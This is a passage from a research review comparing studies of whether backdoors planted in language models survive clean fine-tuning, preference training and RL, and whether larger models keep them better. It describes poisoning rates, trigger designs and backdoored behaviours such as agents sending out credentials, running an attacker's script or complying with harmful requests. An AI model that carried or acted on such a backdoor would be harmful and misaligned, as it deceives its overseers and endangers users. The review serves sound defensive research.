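After SFT, Zhan and colleagues trained the agents with RL on software tasks that didn't contain the trigger. An agent made four attempts at each task. It earned full reward for solving the problem, partial reward for a code change that resembled the correct one, and nothing if it made no change. In the main test, RL changed the attack success rate by at most one percentage point at any model size. The 30B model's rise from 6% to 12% in the second test is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

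These results are a weak test of RL for the 3B and 30B models, because their backdoors had already fallen to 7% or 8% and couldn't fall much further. In the earlier version of the experiment, more of the backdoor remained after SFT, and RL did not reduce it. It went from 49% to 55% in the 3B model and from 40% to 44% in the 7B model. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for agents that use tools and browse websites. RL that rewarded successful outcomes made those agents better at their tasks but did not remove the backdoor.

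Part of the reason may be that Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate for RL a hundred times lower than for SFT. There was also little for the reward to correct, because the agents didn't send the credentials on any of the 100 trigger-free test prompts.

RL preserved what was left of the backdoor in both the 3B and the 7B model. The difference between them arose during SFT.

### From half a billion to 1.5 billion parameters

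Cui and colleagues used much smaller models, and some of their results contradict the 2024 claim. Their models classify a text's sentiment as positive or negative. The backdoor makes the models reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the prompt ends with the trigger.

The researchers compared several ways of inserting this backdoor. BadNet trains the model on poisoned examples, with a fixed string of rare tokens as the trigger. BadNet-CE does the same with trigger tokens chosen to make the backdoor easier to insert. BadEdit changes the weights directly and needs no poisoned training data. The first round of clean training was SFT on 5,000 examples of the same classification task, repeated three times.

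In the table, each cell gives the attack success rate before and after that first round, with retention in brackets.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet | 100% to 70% (70%) | 87% to 4% (5%) | 46% to 0% (0%) |
| BadNet-CE | 100% to 91% (91%) | 100% to 77% (77%) | 100% to 4% (4%) |
| BadEdit | 69% to 48% (70%) | 49% to 53% (100%) | 53% to 54% (100%) |

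For both methods that poison the training data, retention falls as model size increases. For BadNet, this may be due more to how well the backdoor was inserted than to model size, since the backdoor started at only 46% in the 1.5B model.

BadNet-CE gives a better comparison because it started at 100% in every model. Its retention still fell from 91% in the 0.5B Qwen model to 4% in the 1.5B Qwen model, a drop far too large for sampling noise. But the trigger was also longer in the larger model, at ten tokens instead of three, so the effects of size and trigger length can't be separated. Trigger length alone doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the Llama model's 15-token trigger survived much better than the ten-token one, although Llama belongs to another model family.

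More training also closed the gap between the Qwen models. After the second round of SFT, on programming and mathematics, BadNet-CE's attack success rate was 15% in the 0.5B model and 17% in the 1.5B model. However, the researchers mixed clean sentiment examples into the second round only for the two larger models, and those examples may have helped bring the backdoor back in the 1.5B model.

Retention rose with model size only for BadEdit, from 70% to 100%. The rates in the two larger models went up slightly, which Cui and colleagues count as full retention. But the final rates were similar, at 48%, 53% and 54%. Retention was lower in the smallest model mostly because its backdoor started at a higher rate.

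The smallest model also needed more repair, because directly editing its weights left it with 70% accuracy on ordinary sentiment prompts, compared with about 90% for the two larger models. Clean SFT brought it back to 90%, but the larger corrections this required could have disturbed the backdoor. BadEdit's result therefore only weakly supports the idea that size itself protects a backdoor, though it agrees in direction with the 2024 claim.

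### Preference training from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison closest to the 2024 one in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They inserted the same backdoor into Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and into Llama-3 8B, then trained the models to be harmless with either DPO or RL. The backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The trigger is an ordinary sentence at the end of the request, "I need an honest answer, no games."

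The insertion data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were harmful requests paired with refusals. The researchers added the trigger to a small share of these requests and replaced their refusals with compliant answers. Changing 2% of them, or 90 examples, was enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

For clean DPO, the researchers used pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset on harmlessness, again without the trigger. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 0% in the 1.7B model and near zero in the 4B model and both 8B models. Most of these backdoors may have been weak before DPO, because for the main DPO runs the researchers had inserted them by changing only 0.5% of the refusals, or about 22 examples. But in the 1.7B model, the rate after DPO was still 0% when they had changed 4%. With 250 test prompts, a true rate of about 1% could still produce no successes.

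Clean RL also reduced the attack success rate to near zero at every model size. The researchers started from the stronger backdoor, with 2% of the refusals changed, and scored the responses with a reward model they had trained on the harmlessness data.

At these sizes, harmlessness RL did not reproduce the persistence that Hubinger and colleagues saw in their largest models. Persistence may appear only above a certain size, which Anthropic's largest models had passed. Hubinger and colleagues may also have inserted their backdoors more firmly, since 90 examples is very few. Sanderson and colleagues' choice of later training data may also have made the backdoor easier to remove. They used harmful requests much like those in the backdoor examples, so the model only had to treat the trigger sentence as part of another request to refuse. Training on ordinary coding or helpfulness data trains against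 the backdoor much less directly.

Clean training left almost no backdoor behaviour in any model, so it could not have revealed a modest size effect. When the researchers also corrupted the RL preference data to favour the backdoor, the larger models kept it, but the 1.7B model still lost it. In Llama-3 8B, the corrupted data had this effect only if the model already had the backdoor, so RL was not simply teaching the behaviour from scratch.

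Sanderson and colleagues call this a capacity threshold. The evidence for a threshold is weak, because only one model falls below it and that model may have responded less to the reward. The result also concerns training that supports a backdoor, whereas the 2024 claim is about training meant to make a model safe. Still, it is the clearest sign in these experiments that a larger model can keep a backdoor that a smaller one loses.

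The researchers also conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence is that the backdoor works well when the later data is also corrupted. But those runs used corrupted data throughout the later training, so they didn't test whether the backdoor could return after clean training had suppressed it. In a more direct test, the researchers ran clean DPO between inserting the backdoor and the corrupted RL, and the backdoor did not return in Llama-3 8B or Qwen3 8B. This leaves less reason to think that an intact backdoor remained, though it doesn't prove that DPO had erased it, since a different kind of training might have brought it back.

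### Training a model to ignore a known trigger

A developer who knows a trigger can train the model to ignore it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues studied this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), using an 8B model and a smaller one (1B or 1.7B) from each of the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Each model had eight backdoors, with effects such as switching to French or writing in capital letters. To remove one, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the passages contained the trigger but continued normally.

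Removing one backdoor often suppressed others whose triggers were not in the training data. In Llama 8B, for example, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. This tended to happen when the two removals changed the model's internal activations in similar ways.

Bouger and colleagues report how closely the similarity of the internal changes tracked the suppression of other backdoors, using a rank correlation for which 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was strong at both model sizes, with no consistent trend between them. It was 0.88 in the small Llama model and 0.93 in the large one, but fell from 0.95 to 0.90 between the small and large Qwen models. The paper does not compare how easily the small and large models lost their backdoors.

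A size comparison using these models would also need to account for how well the backdoors were learned when they were inserted. The researchers mark 7 of the 24 backdoors in the small models as weakly learned, compared with 2 of the 24 in the large ones. If the small models lost their backdoors sooner, it could be because those backdoors were weaker to begin with.

The experiment's control run tested clean training only on Llama 8B, which kept all eight backdoors through 20 steps (about 84 million tokens) on web text without triggers. By contrast, Cui and colleagues almost removed a backdoor from their 1.5B model with 5,000 sentiment examples. The amount of text is therefore a poor measure of how harsh clean training is. The control probably changed the model very little, because it used only 20 updates and the same kind of text the model had seen during backdoor insertion.

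### What each range of sizes can show

The later training in these experiments varied at least as much as the models did.

| Later training | Model sizes | Backdoor survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean SFT, Cui and colleagues | 0.5B, 1B, 1.5B | Retention fell with size for data poisoning and rose for direct weight editing |
| Clean SFT, Zhan and colleagues | 3B, 7B, 30B total (about 3B active) | Highest at 7B or at 30B, depending on the trigger's position |
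| RL for finished tasks, Zhan and colleagues | 3B, 7B, 30B total (about 3B active) | Little change at any size in the main test |
| DPO for harmlessness, Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Near zero at every size |
| RL for harmlessness, Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Near zero at every size |
| Training to ignore one trigger, Bouger and colleagues | 1B or 1.7B, and 8B | No comparison by size |

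Experiments over ranges this small could detect a steep trend but would probably miss a gradual one. Suppose each doubling of model size added 3 points to the final attack success rate. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters would add less than 4 points, too little to detect with 100 prompts per model, while going from 3 to 70 billion would add almost 14.

None of these models uses more than about 8 billion parameters per token, so the results can't rule out an effect that begins above that size. But they are evidence against the claim that larger models keep backdoors better at every size and under every kind of training. After SFT, larger models sometimes kept backdoors less well than smaller ones, and DPO and RL for harmlessness left almost no backdoor behavior to compare across sizes.

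## Backdoors planted during pretraining

In the experiments so far, researchers inserted backdoors into models that had already finished pretraining. An attacker who can only post text on the web has to act earlier, by poisoning pages that end up in the pretraining data. A model could learn a backdoor from those pages, but the backdoor would then have to last through all the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually SFT followed by DPO, RL or both.

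Poisoned documents appear throughout the pretraining text, so the model can partly forget the backdoor and relearn it many times before pretraining ends. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) found that a model's predictions for a batch of text improve sharply just after it trains on that batch, and that much of the improvement then fades. Post-training also changes the model more than a second developer's fine-tuning does, because the model has to learn to answer requests at all. A backdoor from pretraining may be harder to remove if models tend to revert to pretrained behaviour, a possibility discussed in a later section.

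The hardest part of comparing model sizes is finding a starting rate from which to calculate retention, because a model that has only been pretrained often can't do the task researchers use to test the backdoor.

### The rise from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer size trend than any of the experiments above. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of this text. They then turned the models into command-line agents, which answer a user's request with a command for the computer to run. The backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it.

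All the post-training data was clean. SFT used a mixture of shell tasks, general instructions and safety examples, DPO used pairs of responses about harmful requests, and RL rewarded correct shell commands. One trigger was an ordinary string, a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in normal work. The other was a rare string of unusual punctuation marks that ordinary text doesn't contain. For each trigger and size, the researchers trained three models with different random seeds. The average success rates after RL were:

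| Trigger and measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary string, at least one success in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary string, single attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issues the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The measure makes small probabilities look large. If an agent had a 2% chance of issuing the command on each attempt, whatever the prompt, it would score about 48%.

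The single-attempt rate is more comparable to the attack success rate in the other experiments. It is much lower than the 32-attempt rate, but it rises more steeply with model size. With the ordinary string, the 4B models' single-attempt rate is about 70 times that of the 0.6B models, compared with 7 times on the 32-attempt measure. The size trend is therefore not a result of the choice of measure.

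Final rates varied widely between runs. With the ordinary string and 32 attempts, they ranged from 0.5% to 31% in the 0.6B models, from 24% to 84% in the 1.7B models and from 88% to 97% in the 4B models. The ranges for the two smaller sizes overlap, but every 4B run had a higher rate than any 1.7B run. With the rare string, the 1.7B range overlaps with both of the others.

### How much the models lost after SFT

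These final rates show that the backdoor was more dangerous in the larger models, but those models may have lost at least as much of it as the smaller ones did. The paper's appendix gives the rates after each stage of post-training. Each cell in the table below shows the rate after SFT and the rate after RL, with retention in brackets.

| Trigger and model | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
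| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary string, 0.6B | 14.2% to 13.1% (92%) | 0.7% to 0.7% (100%) |
| Ordinary string, 1.7B | 55.9% to 51.9% (93%) | 14.1% to 10.9% (77%) |
| Ordinary string, 4B | 92.0% to 92.7% (101%) | 48.7% to 50.9% (105%) |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 3.1% to 2.1% (68%) | 0.2% to 0.1% (about 50%) |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 6.8% to 4.0% (59%) | 0.8% to 0.4% (about 50%) |
| Rare string, 4B | 13.1% to 10.5% (80%) | 2.2% to 1.8% (82%) |

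With the ordinary string, the gap between the smallest and largest models was 78 points after SFT and 80 points at the end, so almost all of it existed before DPO and RL began. With the rare string, the gap shrank slightly, from 10.0 points to 8.4.

Retention depends much less on size than the final rates do. On the 32-attempt measure, the models kept 92%, 93% and 101% of the ordinary-string backdoor, from smallest to largest. But this measure detects losses poorly in the 4B models. If an agent's chance of issuing the command fell from 50% to 25% on every prompt, it would still almost certainly issue it at least once in 32 attempts. The single-attempt rates don't have this problem, and they show retention of 100%, 77% and 105%. The 4B models kept the most and the 0.6B models came second, but the 0.6B rate was too low to measure a loss precisely.

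The rare-string results look a little more like a trend of backdoors surviving better in larger models, since the 4B models kept 80% of their original backdoor rate and the smaller models kept 68% and 59%. But one training run accounts for most of this advantage. Hu and colleagues report that run separately, and its rate fell only from 22.5% to 20.0%, so it kept 89%. Subtracting that run from the averages shows that the other two 4B runs together kept about 68%, the same as the 0.6B models.

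DPO and RL were also weak tests of whether the backdoor would persist. Judging by the batch sizes and numbers of examples, the models received about 11,200 updates in SFT, 220 in DPO and 60 in RL. DPO's learning rate was a fortieth of SFT's, and its examples were about harmful requests, which have little to do with shell commands, so it isn't surprising that DPO barely changed the rates. SFT was by far the longest stage and had the most opportunity to remove the backdoor, but there is no good starting rate for that stage.

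### Why the rate after pretraining is not a baseline

Immediately after pretraining, the ordinary string worked on 8.0% of prompts in the 0.6B models, 2.9% in the 1.7B models and 30.2% in the 4B models, even with 32 attempts. If these were the starting rates, retention by the end of RL would be 164%, about 1,800% and 307%, respectively. Clean post-training is very unlikely to have made the link between trigger and command 18 times stronger in the 1.7B models.

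SFT did teach the models the chat format of the test prompts. Before SFT, they also scored about zero on ordinary shell tasks in that format. A model that can't yet answer any request with a command will rarely give the attacker's command, even if it has learned the backdoor well.

Right after pretraining, one of the three 4B models issued the command on 85% of prompts, another on 1.3%, and the third on about 4%, inferred from the average. After SFT, all three issued it on between 84% and 98% of prompts. Two of the models had apparently learned a strong backdoor that hardly showed when pretraining ended.

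The rate after SFT therefore depends on at least three things: how firmly the model learned the backdoor in pretraining, how much of it SFT removed, and how readily the model applies what it learned to a new answer format. Any of these could give a larger model a higher rate, but only the second concerns whether the backdoor survives SFT.

There is some reason to suspect the third, which could be called expression. In the runs described so far, the poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that gave examples of the behaviour, but these worked far less well. With them, the final 32-attempt rate for the ordinary string was only 3.2% in the 4B models and 0.3% or less in the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a model can use a stated fact when it chooses an action, even in a format that never appeared with the fact.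 If larger models are better at this, they would show the backdoor more often without having kept any more of it.

Part of the difference between the two triggers may also be that the backdoor was easier to express in one test than in the other. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared in context attached to an unrelated shell task, so the model had to give the attacker's command instead of the correct answer. Models without the backdoor never issued the command in either test, so the requests alone weren't enough to produce it.

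A better starting measure would be the probability of the command right after pretraining, calculated in ordinary text that mentions the trigger instead of in the chat format. This would resemble the initial strength that Zhan and colleagues calculated for their coding agents. If the command were already more probable in the larger models, those models would have learned the backdoor better. If its probability started equal across sizes and fell further in the small models during SFT, that would be evidence that the backdoor survives SFT better in larger models.

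### The hypothesis about rare associations

Hu and colleagues hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining a low-frequency association, such as the one between trigger and command, through post-training. Retention after SFT gives this hypothesis little support. It could still be right about SFT itself, where a small model might lose a rare association that a large one keeps. But the final rates would look the same if larger models just learned rare associations better during pretraining.

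The models also differed in how much text they trained on relative to their size. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the 0.6B models, 59 for the 1.7B models and 25 for the 4B models. The advantage of this fixed budget is that models of every size trained on the same amount of poisoned and clean text. But the smallest models had nearly seven times as much text per parameter as the largest. If training on other text makes the smallest models lose rare associations, the cause is the ratio of text to parameters. A 4B model trained on about 670 billion tokens would have the same ratio as the 0.6B models, and might then show the backdoor just as rarely.

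A few more runs kept the ratio roughly constant. Each used the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, about a tenth as many as in the main experiment. The success rates are based on 32 attempts.

| Model | Training text | Tokens per parameter | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 15 billion tokens | 25 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion tokens | 24 | 30.1% | 20.8% |
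| 4B | 100 billion tokens | 25 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The final rate now rises and then falls with size, although Hu and colleagues write that success increases with size in every configuration. Retention does rise, from 40% to 69% to 100%, as their hypothesis predicts. But out of 1,000 test prompts, the 0.6B model fell from 15 successes to 6 and the 4B model had 8 both before and after, and these counts are too small to establish a trend.

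Each size also has only one run. The 1.7B model's 20.8% is more than twice the best result of any 1.7B run in the main experiment, which used ten times as many poisoned documents. Either the smaller amount of clean text helped the backdoor a lot, or chance differences between training runs are very large. Such large differences would also weaken the main experiment, where each average comes from three runs.

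The results also don't show that larger models have a special advantage with rare associations. Such an advantage should be most visible when there are the fewest poisoned documents, but with only 250, the backdoor never worked at any model size tested, so the sizes couldn't be compared. At 4 billion parameters, the final rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500, a reversal that Hu and colleagues attribute to the noise of single runs.

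Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in frontier models, but say they lacked the pretraining compute to confirm this. The rise in their main results is a good reason to test larger models. It is weaker evidence that larger models make backdoors harder to remove, because a frontier model could show the backdoor more often for any of the reasons above.

### Which behaviours survived in the first study

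Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through SFT and DPO. (Zhan and colleagues, who trained the coding agents, are a different group.) Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million, 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters, again on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained them to be helpful and harmless chatbots. They tested four behaviours, one of which has no trigger and so isn't a backdoor in the sense used here.

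| Behaviour learned in pretraining | After SFT and DPO | Trend with size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing gibberish when the trigger is present | Survived | No clear trend |
| Repeating the prompt when the trigger is present | Survived | Larger models leaked more |
| Complying with harmful requests when the trigger is present | No measurable loss of safety | No clear trend |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false claim, with no trigger | Survived | No clear trend |

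"Survived" has a weaker meaning here than "retained", because Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the poisoned model still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one after post-training. They had no numerical rate from before SFT for most of the behaviours, because the tests were conversations and the pretrained models weren't yet chatbots. Instead, they give sample outputs, including one in which a 7B model repeats a 50-token prompt exactly.

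The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. After SFT and DPO, poisoned models wrote gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and rates that high would make a size trend hard to see. Zhang and colleagues also tested this backdoor with smaller shares of poisoned text. Results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1% for every model size, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%.

Only the prompt-repeating backdoor became more effective with size. The researchers compared how much of the prompt the backdoor leaked with how much unpoisoned models leaked when given a hand-written request for it. The backdoor leaked slightly less than the hand-written request in the 604M model and more in the larger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at picking up malicious patterns during pretraining. Size may also have a simpler effect. The score depends on copying a long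 text accurately, so a small model could recognise the trigger but score low because it copies badly. Either explanation could hold even if the larger models did not keep more of the backdoor through SFT and DPO.

Bordt and Pawelczyk later reproduced both the gibberish and the prompt-repeating backdoors in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained on 210 billion tokens while running nine other experiments in the same pretraining run. Their replication supports the finding that these backdoors can be inserted, but they tested the model without safety training, so it doesn't show whether the backdoors would survive that training.

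Zhang and colleagues point out that the backdoor for harmful requests seems to contradict the 2024 sleeper agent result, because ordinary safety training left the poisoned models about as safe as unpoisoned ones, even with the trigger. But the safety examples came from the same public dataset as the harmful requests in the poisoned documents, so post-training worked directly against this backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues' preference training, described in the previous section, had a similar advantage.

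The trigger still affected these models, which often answered harmful requests with incoherent text when it was present. Zhang and colleagues think their models may have had too little pretraining to give a coherent harmful answer. Their 7B model was trained on about 14 tokens per parameter, compared with about 166 for the 604M model. If so, judging by a harmfulness score would make the backdoor look gone when the model still responded to the trigger but couldn't produce the intended behaviour. The researchers also mention incomplete training as a possible reason for the lack of clear trends with model size.

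### The same number of documents at every size

Souly and colleagues avoided the uneven ratio of text to parameters by pretraining every model on about 20 tokens per parameter. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and each was trained on the same number of poisoned documents. The backdoor again made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. This measure works on ordinary text, so the models didn't need to learn a chat format first.

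The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers trained three models for each combination of size and number of poisoned documents. They conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned documents and depends little on their share of the text.

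The strength of the effect didn't rise steadily with size either. Souly and colleagues treat an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a success. In the charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, 250 documents produced a final increase of about 240 in the 600M model and more than 400 in the other three. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460, with the two smaller models slightly ahead. These results are about insertion. (The next section considers whether they mean that larger models learn backdoors more easily, since the larger models learned this one despite seeing much more clean text.)

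To study what clean training does to such a backdoor, the researchers switched to Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and public checkpoints from its pretraining. They resumed pretraining with poisoned text that taught the model to switch from English to German after the trigger. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued with clean text for at least 1,700 updates. The rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training batches. With one mixture, the rate fell faster at first than with another, but was higher after 3,000 updates. Souly and colleagues comment that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional property", though they tested only three mixtures and draw no firm conclusion.

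A related test added five batches of poisoned text near the end of Pythia's pretraining and then completed the original schedule of about 1,000 clean updates. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each equal drop took more updates than the last. At first, the model sometimes also switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. In Anthropic's sleeper agent experiments, adversarial training similarly removed false activations but left the backdoor in place.

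Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, which didn't require knowing the trigger. After 250 updates, the backdoor's success rate was almost zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. This resembles the failure of Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests, and suggests that a backdoor's survival depends heavily on whether post-training happens to cover its behaviour. By contrast, nothing in the post-training of Hu and colleagues' agents specifically taught them to refuse to download and run a script.

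All these tests of clean training on Pythia used a single model size, so they can't show whether larger models lose such a backdoor more slowly. Souly and colleagues also state that they did not assess whether their backdoors would persist through realistic post-training. Their gibberish models would suit that test because they cover a twentyfold range of sizes at the same ratio of text to parameters, with three runs each, and the backdoor works at every size before post-training. Researchers could run the same SFT, DPO and RL on all of them and measure how much of the backdoor's initial success rate remains at each size. They would also need to check that the backdoors were about equally strong at the start.

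## Whether larger models learn backdoors more easily

A firmly learned backdoor can outlast a weakly learned one even if the two models are equally easy to change. Suppose a small and a large model receive the same insertion training. Afterwards, the odds of the backdoor response on a triggered prompt are 55 to 1 in the small model and 3,000 to 1 in the large one, so both show the backdoor at least 98% of the time. Clean training then divides the odds by 150 in both models. The attack success rate falls to 27% in the small model but only to 95% in the large one.

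The large model would seem much more resistant to removal, even though the training weakened both backdoors by the same factor. Measuring retention would not correct this mistake, because both models started near 100%. If larger models learn backdoors more strongly from the same data, that could explain some or all of the 2024 result.

### James Bond in three sizes

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) inserted a backdoor into versions of Tk-Instruct, a model that follows written instructions, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models classify negative texts as positive when they contained the trigger phrase "James Bond". They trained each model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, with 100 poisoned examples spread over five of the datasets, and tested it on 13 classification tasks that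 were not in the training data.

The 770M model misclassified about 40% of the triggered negative texts, and the two larger models misclassified nearly all of them. The larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same rate. When every poisoned example had a correct label, which makes the poison harder for a human checker to notice, the 770M model's rate was 25%, compared with 56% for what appears to be the 3B model.

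These rates can't show whether the 11B model learned the backdoor more firmly than the 3B one, since both were already near the maximum. They also depend heavily on training length and learning rate. The 3B model's rate was 21% after two passes through the data and 93% after ten, but only 30% after ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate. With more training, the 770M model might have caught up. The experiment therefore shows that the larger models learned faster under one set of conditions, but not how strong a backdoor each size could eventually learn.

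In Wan and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, the largest model was less affected than a smaller one, though still badly damaged. The poison was meant to teach the model to output a random word or just repeat the trigger phrase in any task that mentioned the trigger. When the trigger was present, scores fell by an average of 36.9 points for the 770M model and 25.0 points for the 11B model.

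That difference of 12 points may be partly noise. When the researchers spread the poison over 18 training tasks and repeated the run, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points. With 36 tasks, it ranged only from 42.9 to 46.0. The score also measures damage more than learning, because many poisoned models produced a single character or ended the answer at once instead of repeating the trigger phrase as trained.

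### Other comparisons of insertion

Two other experiments support Wan and colleagues' first result. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that larger models trained on images paired with captions were easier to poison and gave less variable results. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, and one with 5 million learned it in only some runs. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested language models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which learned secret responses to secret prompts from poisoned pretraining text. The statistical evidence that a model had learned the responses was strongest for the largest model.

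*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reports the opposite. Its trigger has several pieces in different parts of the prompt, and the backdoor is meant to activate only when all of them are present. LLaMA-7B reached a 100% attack success rate with 3% of the training examples poisoned, while the 13B model needed at least 5% poisoned to do about as well, and the 30B model needed 10%. The paper suggests that a model with more parameters needs more data to adjust them all. Given the other results, that can't be a general rule, but it may apply to complicated triggers or to this experiment's training settings.

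A larger model may also learn a backdoor that works across more prompt formats. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters learned a backdoor from prompts in a single format. When tested on 12 new formats, the backdoor stayed more effective in the larger models. The attack success rate on the 6B model was above 90% in all 12. Such a backdoor could seem more persistent after safety training just because it still works when that training changes how people prompt the model.

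Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents works at every model size is harder to interpret, because their larger models saw more clean text along with the same amount of poison. They argue that if the extra clean text weakens a backdoor even slightly, the larger models must have learned more from each poisoned document to end up with the same result. But if it has no effect, the larger models need not have learned more from each one. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, shrinking the training set while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed hardly changed the success rate, which suggests that the effect of clean data may be very small. Clean updates did slowly weaken the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests on Pythia, but those updates came after the poison instead of being mixed with it.

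### Twenty-four models up to 72 billion parameters

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tried to resolve these mixed results by testing many more models in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. Their revised version for the AAAI conference, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), reports 24 open models, up from 23 in the earlier version. The models range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and belong to eight series: three versions of Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two of Qwen (1.5 and 2), the first two of Gemma, and Yi 1.5.

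Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so the largest dose was 100 examples. There were three kinds of poisoned data:

- Harmful QA mixed answers to harmful requests into passages from books. It tested whether poison could undo a model's safety training.
- Sentiment Steering mixed hostile commentary about Joe Biden into the same kind of passages, to make the model politically biased.
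- Code Backdoor used a modified version of Hubinger and colleagues' code data, with 2024 as the safe year and 2025 as the trigger.

Only Code Backdoor has a trigger, so the other two datasets don't insert backdoors in the sense used here.

To measure susceptibility, the researchers scored each model's responses before and after training and took the difference. For the code backdoor, the score runs from −1 for high-quality safe code to 1 for high-quality vulnerable code, with useless code at 0. They then fitted the equation

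learned score = α + γ + β log N,

where N is the number of parameters, α is a constant for each model series and γ is a constant for each poisoning rate. Because each series has its own constant, β reflects differences between sizes within a series. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour.

The table shows the results after five passes through the data. The last two columns cover Gemma 2, which Bowen and colleagues analysed separately because its trend seemed to go in the opposite direction.

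| Dataset | β for all series (standard error) | p-value | β for Gemma 2 | Probability that Gemma 2's trend is negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful QA | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | −0.141 | Over 99.9% |
| Code Backdoor | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

Larger models clearly learned more from the first two datasets. For the code backdoor, the estimate is positive but not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with a modest size effect or with none. If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in parameters would raise the score by about 0.055 on a scale two points wide, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.13.

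The trend for the code backdoor becomes significant after most passes if Gemma 2 is left out, but removing the series with the most contrary trend tends to make the remaining trend look stronger. Bowen and colleagues corrected for this kind of selection problem when they estimated Gemma 2's own trend, by pulling the estimates for all eight series towards their average. The regression without Gemma 2 has no such correction. The case for treating Gemma 2 as an exception on the code backdoor is also weak, since a 64% probability is not much higher than 50%.

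It is also unclear whether the larger Gemma 2 models resist poisoning. The smallest one, with 2 billion parameters, was more vulnerable than other models of its size, which could also explain why vulnerability fell as model size increased. In the 2024 version, the researchers suggest that distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) might be responsible.

### Does the code score measure learning?

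The score also has a problem as a measure of how strongly a model learned the backdoor, because it combines whether the code is vulnerable with how good the code is. Two models could both switch from safe to vulnerable code on every triggered task, but the one that writes better code would move further along the scale. Larger models usually write better code, so some of the positive trend may reflect ability. Bowen and colleagues chose the score deliberately, because a model must both attempt harm and be capable of it to be dangerous. That makes sense for estimating danger, but comparing the initial strength of backdoors requires the probability of the backdoor response.

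All the models also trained with the same learning rate. As with removal, the same rate may be harsher for a large model than for a small one, and it can greatly affect insertion, as it did with Wan and colleagues' 3B model. The researchers used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the original weights at low precision to save memory. They think full fine-tuning would probably give similar results, but they did not test it.

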